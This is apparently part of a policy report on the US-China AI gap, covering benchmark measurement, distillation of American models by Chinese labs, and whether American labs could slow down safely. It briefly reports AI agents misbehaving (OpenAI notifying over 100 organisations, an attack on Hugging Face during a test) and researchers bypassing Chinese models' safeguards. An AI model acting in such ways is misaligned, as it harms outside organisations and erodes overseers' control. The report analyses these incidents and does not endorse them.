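After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, some observers concluded that the United States had lost its lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which produces the part of a website or program that users see. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes a report in which Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap and that the gap was now a matter of weeks.

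Kimi K3's front-end result was real, but it didn't carry over to other fields. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, The Decoder reported about 39% for Kimi K3 and close to 90% for some American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the American models. In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, against step 28.5 for the strongest American models. When the testers asked for working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models ran code of their own choosing on the target about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. The overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 rests on that one benchmark, so it is less certain than the other estimates.

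In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Kimi K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index lay exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If that score is right, the model was about as good as earlier Chinese models suggested it would be, and people were surprised because they were looking at one leaderboard.

Forecasts of parity have been wrong before. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), Heim, then at the think tank RAND, expected Chinese models to match American capabilities that year. They came close on some rankings, but at the end of the year they were still well behind on Epoch's index. Heim did not think parity would be decisive, because the United States had far more compute for deploying its models.

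Estimates of the American lead from the end of 2026 are back near the long-run average. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models six and a half months behind in December, across dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) cited an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The nine months in its headline is a projection of how wide the gap might become with tighter chip rules and defences against distillation.

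### How a gap can be 3% and seven months

The American lead looks almost negligible when expressed as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index 2026 put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from October, puts the gap at around 3%.

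The Stanford figure shows why these numbers shouldn't be read as a share of ability. It comes from Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a rating of 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of 1,464, but that percentage depends on where the scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would become 1.6% without any model having changed. Only the difference in points is meaningful, and under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point advantage means winning about 56% of the votes. Both models answer many of the questions people ask chatbots well, so the vote could be this close even if the models differed greatly on hard problems.

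Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). In December 2025 the best American score was 153.99, and Qwen3-Max scored 145.28. That gap of 8.71 points is under 6% of the American score, but at 14 points a year it equals about seven and a half months of progress.

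The conversion is less precise than the decimals suggest, because models come out at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a lagging model usually scores between two earlier frontier models, so the lag depends on which of the two you count from. On Epoch's index, for example, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored above OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, and below o1, from December 2024. Its lag was eight and a half months counting from o1-mini, or five and a half counting from o1. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through both countries' scores and compare the lines.

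Even the same index can produce quite different lags. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have been an average of four months and 8 points behind closed ones. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be a lag of nearly seven months.

Changing a test can also widen or narrow the measured gap. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a range of benchmarks, scored Kimi K3 at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 63 in August 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported Artificial Analysis's scores as 47 for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The company had changed its method in between, and Chinese models did worse on some of the tests it added. The jump from 3 points to 18 therefore shouldn't be read as three months of American progress, nor the original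 3 points as parity.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

All of these lags are measured between public releases. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese lab finishes and releases an equal one in October. The releases are six months apart, but the American lab had the capability nine months before the Chinese lab. ChinaTalk argues that this happens regularly, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. Its author therefore adds about two months to Epoch's average, which would make the lead roughly nine months. The two months are a personal estimate, and outsiders can't easily check how long any lab holds a model back.

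People in Washington have drawn opposite conclusions from similar estimates of the US lead. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead" and so every month counts, while Amodei would use some of those months for safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the country to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer.

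For the argument about a single lab, it is enough to know whether one exit would cost the United States more than its lead.

### What one lab's exit would cost

A country's frontier is its best model, so one lab's exit lowers it only if that lab is in the lead, and then only to the level of the next lab's best model. The immediate loss from one exit, (1 − *r*)*c* in the earlier formula, is therefore at most the gap between the best models of the top two American labs.

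The table compares labs by their Epoch AI scores from December 2025. The last column converts each lab's distance from the top score into months, at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer and model | Score | Months behind the top |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 0 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.93 | 3.5 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI), Grok 4 | 147.42 | 5.6 |
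| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | 145.28 | 7.5 |

If Google had closed its AI lab that month, the American frontier would have fallen back by 1.7 months and China would have stayed almost six months behind. Even if China had gained a month for every month the United States lost (a *k* of 1), the lead would have shrunk by only 3.4 months. If Anthropic had closed, the frontier would not have moved, because two American labs were ahead of it. If the top three American labs had all closed, the best remaining American model would have been Grok 4, which was still slightly ahead of Alibaba's.

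The distances were similar in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 167 points on the index and the model Anthropic released on 1 September had 165, which is again a gap of about 1.7 months. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. So the best Chinese model was three or four times as far behind as the next American lab.

Every model that set a record on the index between March 2023 and September 2026 was American, but the lead often moved between companies. By Epoch's count, it changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and a lab typically kept it for about seven weeks. In 2025, for example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record from OpenAI on 31 March with 144.63 points, and OpenAI's o3 took it back on 16 April with 147.06. If Google had never released its model and OpenAI had kept to its schedule, the top American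 score would have been two points lower for 16 days.

This bears on the defender's reply that a lab forgoes its contribution again every year it stays out. A country's frontier is the level its best lab has reached, not the sum of what all its labs contribute. While the other labs keep up their own pace, one lab's absence therefore sets the country back only in the weeks when that lab would have been ahead. Those weeks recur, but they don't add up to a steadily wider gap.

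A general index could hide one lab's large lead in a particular field, most obviously cyberattack. According to AISI, two models made the jump in that field in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In CAISI's test of building attacks from known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and China's GLM-5.2 21%. On the hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Mythos Preview. Without Anthropic, the best American model for building attacks that spring would have been weaker, but it would still have scored nearly twice as high as the Chinese one.

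Counts of American labs ahead of China vary with the measure and the date. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies against a changing group of dozens in China. Tom's Hardware, using the Artificial Analysis ranking of November 2026, put four American companies ahead of the best Chinese model: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. By either count, at least two American companies would remain if one dropped out. In December 2025 three Chinese companies (Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek) were within a point of each other on Epoch's index, so losing one Chinese lab would also have made little difference to China's frontier.

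### What the calculation leaves out

The scores are too imprecise to show which American lab was ahead. Epoch AI's range is 151.5 to 159.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 148.8 to 157.2 for GPT-5.2, so the two could have been level or several months apart. The repeated changes of leader are better evidence than any one pair of scores that the labs are close.

A harder problem is that every score was recorded while all the labs were competing. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have felt less pressure and released o3 or GPT-5.5 later. In Gan's model of three labs, rivals do ease off when one adopts a much slower pace. American labs also learn from one another's products, so the remaining labs would have fewer ideas to borrow. But the departing lab's engineers, customers and chips could speed them up. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. For one lab's exit to put China first, though, the remaining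 American labs would have to lose about half a year, several times the usual gap between them.

Having several leading labs also protects the United States less than it might seem, because the same event could stop more than one of them. The labs depend on a small number of chip suppliers, and a dangerous flaw in one lab's models may well appear in another's. If Anthropic left in the same year that a serious accident halted OpenAI, the United States would be relying on Google and the next-best labs.

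If a slowdown binds all American labs, none can move ahead to replace another, so the relevant lead is the whole American lead over China, whether that is four months or nine.

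## How much Chinese progress depends on American progress

Chinese labs have stayed about seven months behind American ones, on average, with far less compute. If American work keeps them that close, slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too, and the foreign response, *k*, would be negative. ChinaTalk calls the advantage of coming second "drafting", after the way cyclists save effort by riding behind the leader, out of the wind.

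### What a follower gains

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is the form of dependence that gets the most attention. American developers have no stronger model to copy and have used up most of the text on the internet, so they rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model is given a goal, such as solving a hard mathematics problem, and experiments until something works. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American developers now spend more than half their computing resources on this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that trains on the finished solutions avoids paying for the failed attempts. Distillation is also an ordinary technique. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), developers distil their own models to make smaller ones, and OpenAI offers customers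 tools for it. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Methods also spread as researchers gossip, change jobs, and work out from public information what a rival must have done, as Anson Ho describes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs had their own within months, some using several times less compute.

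Chinese labs can follow quickly partly because they know an idea works. Once one lab has succeeded, others will risk money on the same idea. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports, from a single unnamed source, that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. The company had also been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis. An American slowdown could not undo what Chinese labs learned from ChatGPT, but it could delay the next breakthrough they would learn from.

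A follower can also save money by waiting. Frontier labs pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Months later, suppliers often sell the same material more widely and for far less. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical example of two identical labs, one of which waits and pays a tenth of the price. The lab that waits gets the same training and can spend the savings on something else.

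The effect of theft is harder to express as a steady number of months. Spies could steal research secrets, or they could steal a frontier model's parameters and have the finished model without training one.

Chinese labs also depend on American chips, which they can use without following anyone's research. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to provide about two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy some legally, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fell just under the export limits. They get others from smugglers, but their largest source is renting, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase holding 15 hard drives of training data, to train a model on about 300 rented servers. After Washington tightened its rules on such rentals in the autumn of 2026, Z.ai postponed releases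 because it had fewer chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

These routes explain a good deal about how far behind China is, but less about *k*, because they would stay open if American labs merely slowed their research.

### From 16 times the compute to six and a half months

The best-known attempt to measure, in months, how much distillation helps Chinese labs comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. According to ChinaTalk's account of IFP's analysis, the top American labs have access to roughly 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Capability has risen fairly regularly with compute, so that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch AI observes.

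The arithmetic is easier to follow in doublings. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling of compute buys the same amount of time, each is worth 3.25 months. The whole estimate then fits in one line:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(*R*) − *D*,

where *R* is the American advantage in compute and *D* is the number of months that distillation recovers. A *D* of 6.5 months equals two doublings, or four times the compute. That is why 80,000 Hours can describe the same estimate as a gift of four times as many chips.

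To arrive at *D*, IFP drew on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's output, starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Training on 800,000 examples raised one small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to the Hindustan Times article. Ho reports that R1 itself, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Of the models trained on its output, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

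How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Ho finds that it cut the training compute needed for a given score severalfold on graduate-level science questions, but by multiple orders of magnitude on a set of mathematics problems. In the R1 experiments, DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see all of its reasoning. A company that distils Claude through disguised accounts sees less and has to work around Anthropic's defences, so those experiments may overstate how well the method would work there. ChinaTalk, which relies on IFP's figure, calls the evidence behind it useful but scarce.

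Ho's own estimate is the nearest thing to a check. He looked for cases in which a distilled model did well across many tests at once. Olmo 3, an open model that used distillation among other techniques, beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training text, and he treats that as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they imitate and only somewhat worse. He tentatively concludes that distillation can be worth several times the compute, but probably not ten times. If "several" means three to six, the formula gives about five to eight months, a range that includes IFP's 6.5.

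Other estimates are similar. In the Hindustan Times article, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft says that the gap, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. In an August 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP wrote that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. IFP took that number from an American industry estimate, so the number may come from the companies that complain of being copied. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only part of it.

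The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* cites the steadiness of the gap as further evidence, arguing that a constant lag of a few months fits a cycle of copying and release better than independent invention. But Ho attributes the steady gap to the ratio of the two countries' compute, which has probably not changed much. Both explanations predict a constant lag, so observing one doesn't show which is right.

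### Why the compute ratios disagree

IFP's result depends on the ratio of 16, and others use quite different ratios. Scott Alexander uses 10 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten). Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about 5. IFP's August report contains two more. Most of the disagreement arises because these sources count different things. The last column applies the formula above to each ratio, before any allowance for distillation.

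| American advantage | What it compares | Source | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 times | High-end AI compute each country controls | Federal Reserve, cited by Just Security | 8 months |
| 10 times | All the compute on each side | Astral Codex Ten | 11 months |
| 10 times | Compute each country has access to | IFP, August report | 11 months |
| 16 times | Compute the top labs in each country have access to, including rentals | IFP, cited by ChinaTalk | 13 months |
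| 50 to 100 times | Compute each country's side produces | IFP, August report | Does not apply |

The figure in the bottom row is so high because it leaves out foreign chips that China buys, smuggles or rents. The gap in production is 50 to 100 times, but those chips reduce the gap in access to about 10 times. Anthropic cites an estimate of roughly 11 times, but that estimate assumes Washington tightens its restrictions further.

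Chip counts are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Two chips with the same peak speed can perform very differently in practice if one has less memory or worse software.

A comparison of frontier models should count the labs' own compute, since much of a country's total goes to other work. The choice greatly affects how much of China's progress is left to explain. If the American advantage in compute is 16-fold, the expected lead is 13 months, six more than the observed seven. If it is 10-fold, about four months are left to explain. If it is 5-fold, the expected lead is eight months, and China is almost exactly where its chips would put it without any help from distillation.

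Estimates also differ on how much time a compute advantage is worth. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, while IFP's scaling gives 11 months. If he is right, Chinese labs are making up at least five months by some means, and possibly more than a year.

### What the American developers have disclosed

Most of the evidence about the scale of distillation comes from the companies whose models Chinese labs copy. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published accounts early in 2026. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic's was the most detailed. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said about 13 million of those exchanges were MiniMax's and focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software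 over many steps by itself.

In its September report, Anthropic accused five Chinese firms of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months. It attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, more than nine times the total it had reported for all three firms in February, and said Alibaba had concentrated on software engineering and other long tasks. It said Xiaomi, the phone maker, had harvested its customers' coding sessions. In both disclosures, one company accounted for more than four fifths of the traffic.

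The September report also weakened an earlier argument that it was mostly small companies that used distillation. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* had explained the practice by a shortage of data at independent labs, and pointed out that Anthropic had not caught China's technology giants doing it. Alibaba is one of those giants. Such companies may still need distillation less, because they have their own data.

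The number of messages is a poor measure of what a lab learned from them. Nathan Lambert, who examined the February accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, judged the likely effect of the alleged distillation "very mixed". He writes that concentrated use in one field can greatly improve a model in that field, but that much of what people call distillation is routine work, such as using a model to clean up existing data. Ho is more impressed by the quantities. Developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), and he estimates that MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Claude.

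Some evidence comes from a study led by a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes. The researchers bypassed the safeguards of several Chinese models and asked them about their origins. Alibaba's Qwen-Max answered that it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. This is some evidence that developers trained these models on answers collected from American ones, though a model could also pick up such statements from the many chatbot answers that people have posted online.

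The accusers compete with the companies they accuse and want the government's help. Anthropic has asked Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. But the Hindustan Times article reports that Anthropic's countermeasures might lose it 5–7% of its revenue, and its willingness to accept that loss suggests that it believes its own account. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict models because of it.

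Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. The White House has gone further than the developers in the case of Kimi K3. It claims that Moonshot trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American labs, CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports. China's embassy called these accusations entirely unfounded, Heffernan writes.

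American developers now hide more of their models' reasoning and look harder for suspicious use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. The benefit to distillers may not fall by as much. If MiniMax did get 100 billion tokens, losing 96% of them would leave 4 billion, enough to distil R1.

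### The case against dependence

*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese progress would continue without access to closed American models, and wouldn't slow substantially. According to the paper, training on a stronger model's output gives Chinese labs a good and fairly cheap start on reasoning, but isn't the main source of their progress. Ho partly agrees. A model that works well across many kinds of task usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, and a lab has to build the systems for that itself.

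Chinese labs can also make advances of their own. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to process long text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute because it scores a group of answers against one another. DeepSeek published both, so American labs could use them too. Ho argues more generally that a lab with a lot of compute can copy one with little, especially when the smaller lab releases its models openly.

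Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for American use of Chinese open models in research papers and patents. Researchers in the United States, including some at companies, work with these models about as readily as Chinese researchers do, but the models rarely appear in American patents. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and procurement rules keep them out of the patents, and that American firms rely on them more than the patents show. Each country therefore depends on the other to some degree, although ChinaTalk thinks American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones.

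A more ambitious version of the case is that scarcity made Chinese labs inventive and American export controls pushed China towards self-reliance. Jin and colleagues found some support for it. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute. Around major American policy announcements, developers in China also made more copies of open language-model projects to build on, with weekly copies per project rising by 0.143 in China and 0.012 in the United States. These are correlations, and Chinese open models were becoming better and more popular in the same years for other reasons. Anthropic replies that Beijing had launched its main programmes for a domestic chip industry years before the controls.

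Ho doubts that a shortage of compute speeds up innovation, and thinks it more likely that labs with more compute innovate faster. A lab with few chips does have a reason to try risky methods that might save a lot of compute, while a rival with an enormous training run has more to lose from a failed experiment. But finding new methods takes many experiments, which consume most of the compute at AI labs, and some inventions help more at larger scale. Richer labs can also hire more of the best people. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and reasoning models.

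Domestic chips could eventually free Chinese labs from dependence on Western chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China asks whether that is technically plausible. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

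The quantity of Chinese chips is the larger problem. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. But when Washington approved H200 sales in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying them to protect Chinese chipmakers. Beijing is evidently willing to accept slower progress now in order to become independent later.

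Some Chinese executives worry that copying will keep them in second place. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling any other company's models. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House, but *The Imitation Trap* cites a different reason from LatePost, a Chinese outlet. In its paraphrase, Zhang said distillation only reproduces what Claude can already do, so it can narrow the gap but is unlikely to put a company ahead. If ByteDance keeps up with its Chinese rivals under the ban, that would be better evidence against heavy dependence on American progress than anything published so far.

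### From months of help to the sign of *k*

None of these estimates is an estimate of *k*. IFP's 6.5 months is the total benefit of distillation, whereas *k* depends on how that benefit changes when the American frontier moves. One more assumption connects them. Let *A* be the American frontier and *B* the level that Chinese labs could reach with their own compute and ideas. Suppose that distillation lets them recover a fixed share *s* of the distance between the two. Chinese capability is then

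*C* = *B* + *s*(*A* − *B*).

If *A* falls by one month and *B* stays the same, *C* falls by *s* months, so *k* = −*s*. IFP's estimate that distillation recovers half the distance gives a *k* of −0.5. Ho's range, read as three to six times the compute, gives a *k* between −0.4 and −0.65. If the sceptics are right and distillation recovers only a tenth of the distance, *k* is −0.1. IFP's figure matches Gan's, but Gan's is illustrative, so the match doesn't confirm the estimate.

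Distillation might not work proportionally. If a follower can always reproduce what the leader had several months earlier, however few chips it has, then *k* is −1 and the gap stays the same whatever the leader does. If distillation gives a fixed benefit of 6.5 months as long as there is a stronger model to learn from, *k* is zero until the gap has nearly closed. The published estimates don't distinguish between these possibilities.

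All of them make the direct effect of drafting negative or zero. For *k* to be positive overall, American restraint would have to raise *B* by enough to outweigh what Chinese labs lost. That could happen if those labs gained customers and engineers, or if having less to copy pushed them into original work they would otherwise have put off. Zhang's worry about imitation gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously, but nobody has estimated how large the effect would be.

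The calculation is different for a single lab, because *A* hardly changes when one lab leaves. Chinese labs would lose a particular model to learn from. By Anthropic's own account, Claude has been a favourite source for coding, the field in which ChinaTalk thinks China has gained most from following American labs. If Anthropic closed, Chinese labs could switch to OpenAI's or Google's models, and their own models might be slightly worse at coding even if the American frontier stayed where it was. Anthropic could get much of the same effect without closing if its defences against distillation held.

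## Estimates of what an American slowdown would do to the lead

In a passage of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and that if they go further, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He applies this limit to a joint slowdown by the leading American labs, so a seven-month lead would let the United States give up seven months of progress.

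The rule assumes that Chinese labs keep the same pace whatever American labs do, which makes *k* zero. If Chinese labs slow down too, American labs can slow down more without losing their lead. In the second half of 2026 several analysts tried to estimate how much more, and most concluded that the United States could slow down considerably and stay ahead. Their estimates share some inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

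### Limits on research and delays before release

ChinaTalk examined what would happen to Chinese AI if American labs slowed down. Its answer depends on the kind of slowdown. A limit on research inputs might cap compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. A release delay lets labs build at full speed but makes them hold each new model longer for safety tests.

ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead under input limits, but probably not all of it. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took, so a lab that gives up a large share of its chips loses proportionally less ground. Chinese labs are also short of chips, which makes it hard for them to take advantage of an American slowdown. They would also have less American work to learn from, and ChinaTalk thinks they would be 13 to 14 months behind today if they could not learn from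 it at all.

Delaying releases looks even better for the American lead. ChinaTalk supposes that learning from American models saves Chinese labs six months, and that American labs hold their models back for an extra six months before release. Chinese labs would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the two countries' best models may hardly change.

The table gives estimates of how an American slowdown would change the lead under different Chinese responses. It starts from ChinaTalk's estimates that Chinese models are seven months behind public American models and nine months behind the best models inside American labs. The other figures are this report's calculations.

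| Situation | Gap between released models | Gap counting unreleased American models |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 7 months | 9 months |
| Six-month delay, Chinese progress unaffected | 1 month | 9 months |
| Six-month delay, Chinese labs slip by three months | 4 months | 12 months |
| Six-month delay, Chinese labs slip by six months | 7 months | 15 months |

The middle case matches IFP's estimate that distillation recovers about half the distance to the American frontier. In that case, the public gap nearly halves while the real gap grows by a third, so anyone watching the leaderboards would conclude that China was catching up. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Z.ai, warns in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap may already be widening unseen because American companies have many unreleased models.

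The table leaves out the revenue and customer feedback that American labs would lose during a delay, a loss that could slow their research. Release delays also do little about the danger that prompted Amodei's essay. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a longer wait before release would not have stopped it. ChinaTalk doesn't count release delays as pacing because capability grows as fast as before, though it notes that a government could combine delays with input limits.

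ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own labs without waiting for an agreement with China.

### What halving American compute would cost

IFP's figures can be used for a rough estimate, which is this report's own, of how much an input limit would shorten the American lead. In the logarithmic formula, the 16-fold American compute advantage is worth 13 months, or 3.25 months per doubling. Halving American compute would therefore reduce the 13 months to 9.75. Chinese labs recover 6.5 months through distillation, so the lead would fall from 6.5 months to 3.25.

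The drafting term is the least certain number here, so the next table varies it. The last column gives the cut in American compute that would bring the two countries level.

| Months Chinese labs gain from drafting | Lead now | Lead after halving American compute | Cut that erases the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 9.75 | 94% |
| 3.25 | 9.75 | 6.5 | 88% |
| 6.5 (IFP's estimate) | 6.5 | 3.25 | 75% |
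| 9.75 | 3.25 | 0 | 50% |

Only the third row fits the gap that most tests of released models show. For the bottom row to be right, compute would have to be worth more than IFP thinks, because Chinese models are more than three months behind. The upper rows are best read as forecasts of what happens if American defences against distillation hold. If those defences cut the benefit of distillation in half, American labs could halve their compute and keep today's lead.

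There is some evidence that the defences work. One unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* says better safeguards are part of the reason Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is late. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

 

Coding is harder to protect because Claude's actions, such as editing a file or running a test, appear on the developer's own machine. A Chinese lab can train on those actions without seeing the model's reasoning, and can check the code by running it. ChinaTalk also describes a grey market in which Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some of these resellers sell their users' prompts and Claude's answers as training data.

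The table also uses a fixed number of months for drafting. If drafting instead lets Chinese labs close half the gap, whatever its size, halving American compute leaves a lead of 4.9 months, and the lead disappears only when the two sides have equal compute.

The length of a slowdown matters as well as its depth. The 3.25 months is a one-off loss, after which American labs would advance at their old speed. But labs also use compute for experiments, so their lead may keep shrinking if they have fewer chips. The next table shows how long a 6.5-month lead would last at different speeds of American progress.

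| Speed of American progress | No Chinese response (*k* = 0) | Chinese progress falls by half as much (*k* = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| Half speed | 13 months | 26 months |
| Three-quarter speed | 26 months | 52 months |

Amodei's rule corresponds to the middle column. If the lead were four months, the low end of the measurements, every figure would be more than a third shorter.

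### A lead measured in chips

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, takes the safety case for pacing as given and considers whether the US could slow down without giving up too much of its advantage. Labs might, for example, cap the compute they use for research while deploying AI as before. Parrack argues that the real American advantage to guard is compute, where he puts the US ahead by about nine to one and by several years, rather than the lead in months.

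American compute is spread over more companies, so a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips let a lab run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some work has to happen in sequence. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is close to the square root of 3.5. An American lab could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with about 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. It could also use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese lab and still widen its lead.

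If research speed also scales with the square root of compute for smaller changes, halving a lab's compute would lower its research speed to about 70% of its previous level. A 6.5-month lead would then last almost two years even if Chinese labs did not slow down.

If an American lab only matched a Chinese lab's research speed, its lead would still shrink towards zero, because the Chinese lab also learns from the leader's work. Chinese labs would gain less from this as the gap narrowed.

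Parrack adds that rushing is not always faster. Forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks or months by the autumn of 2026, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If working more slowly prevents such setbacks, it makes up for some of the time lost.

He also thinks pacing would give labs time to protect themselves from spies, and that a lead means little without that protection. Citing RAND, he writes that the labs are not on course to keep out a determined state. An input limit makes a stolen model weaker than it would otherwise have been, while a release delay leaves it just as strong and further ahead of anything public the thieves could have learned from.

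### If China pools its chips or the controls fail

Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its compute when the United States can't, export controls might fail during the slowdown, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

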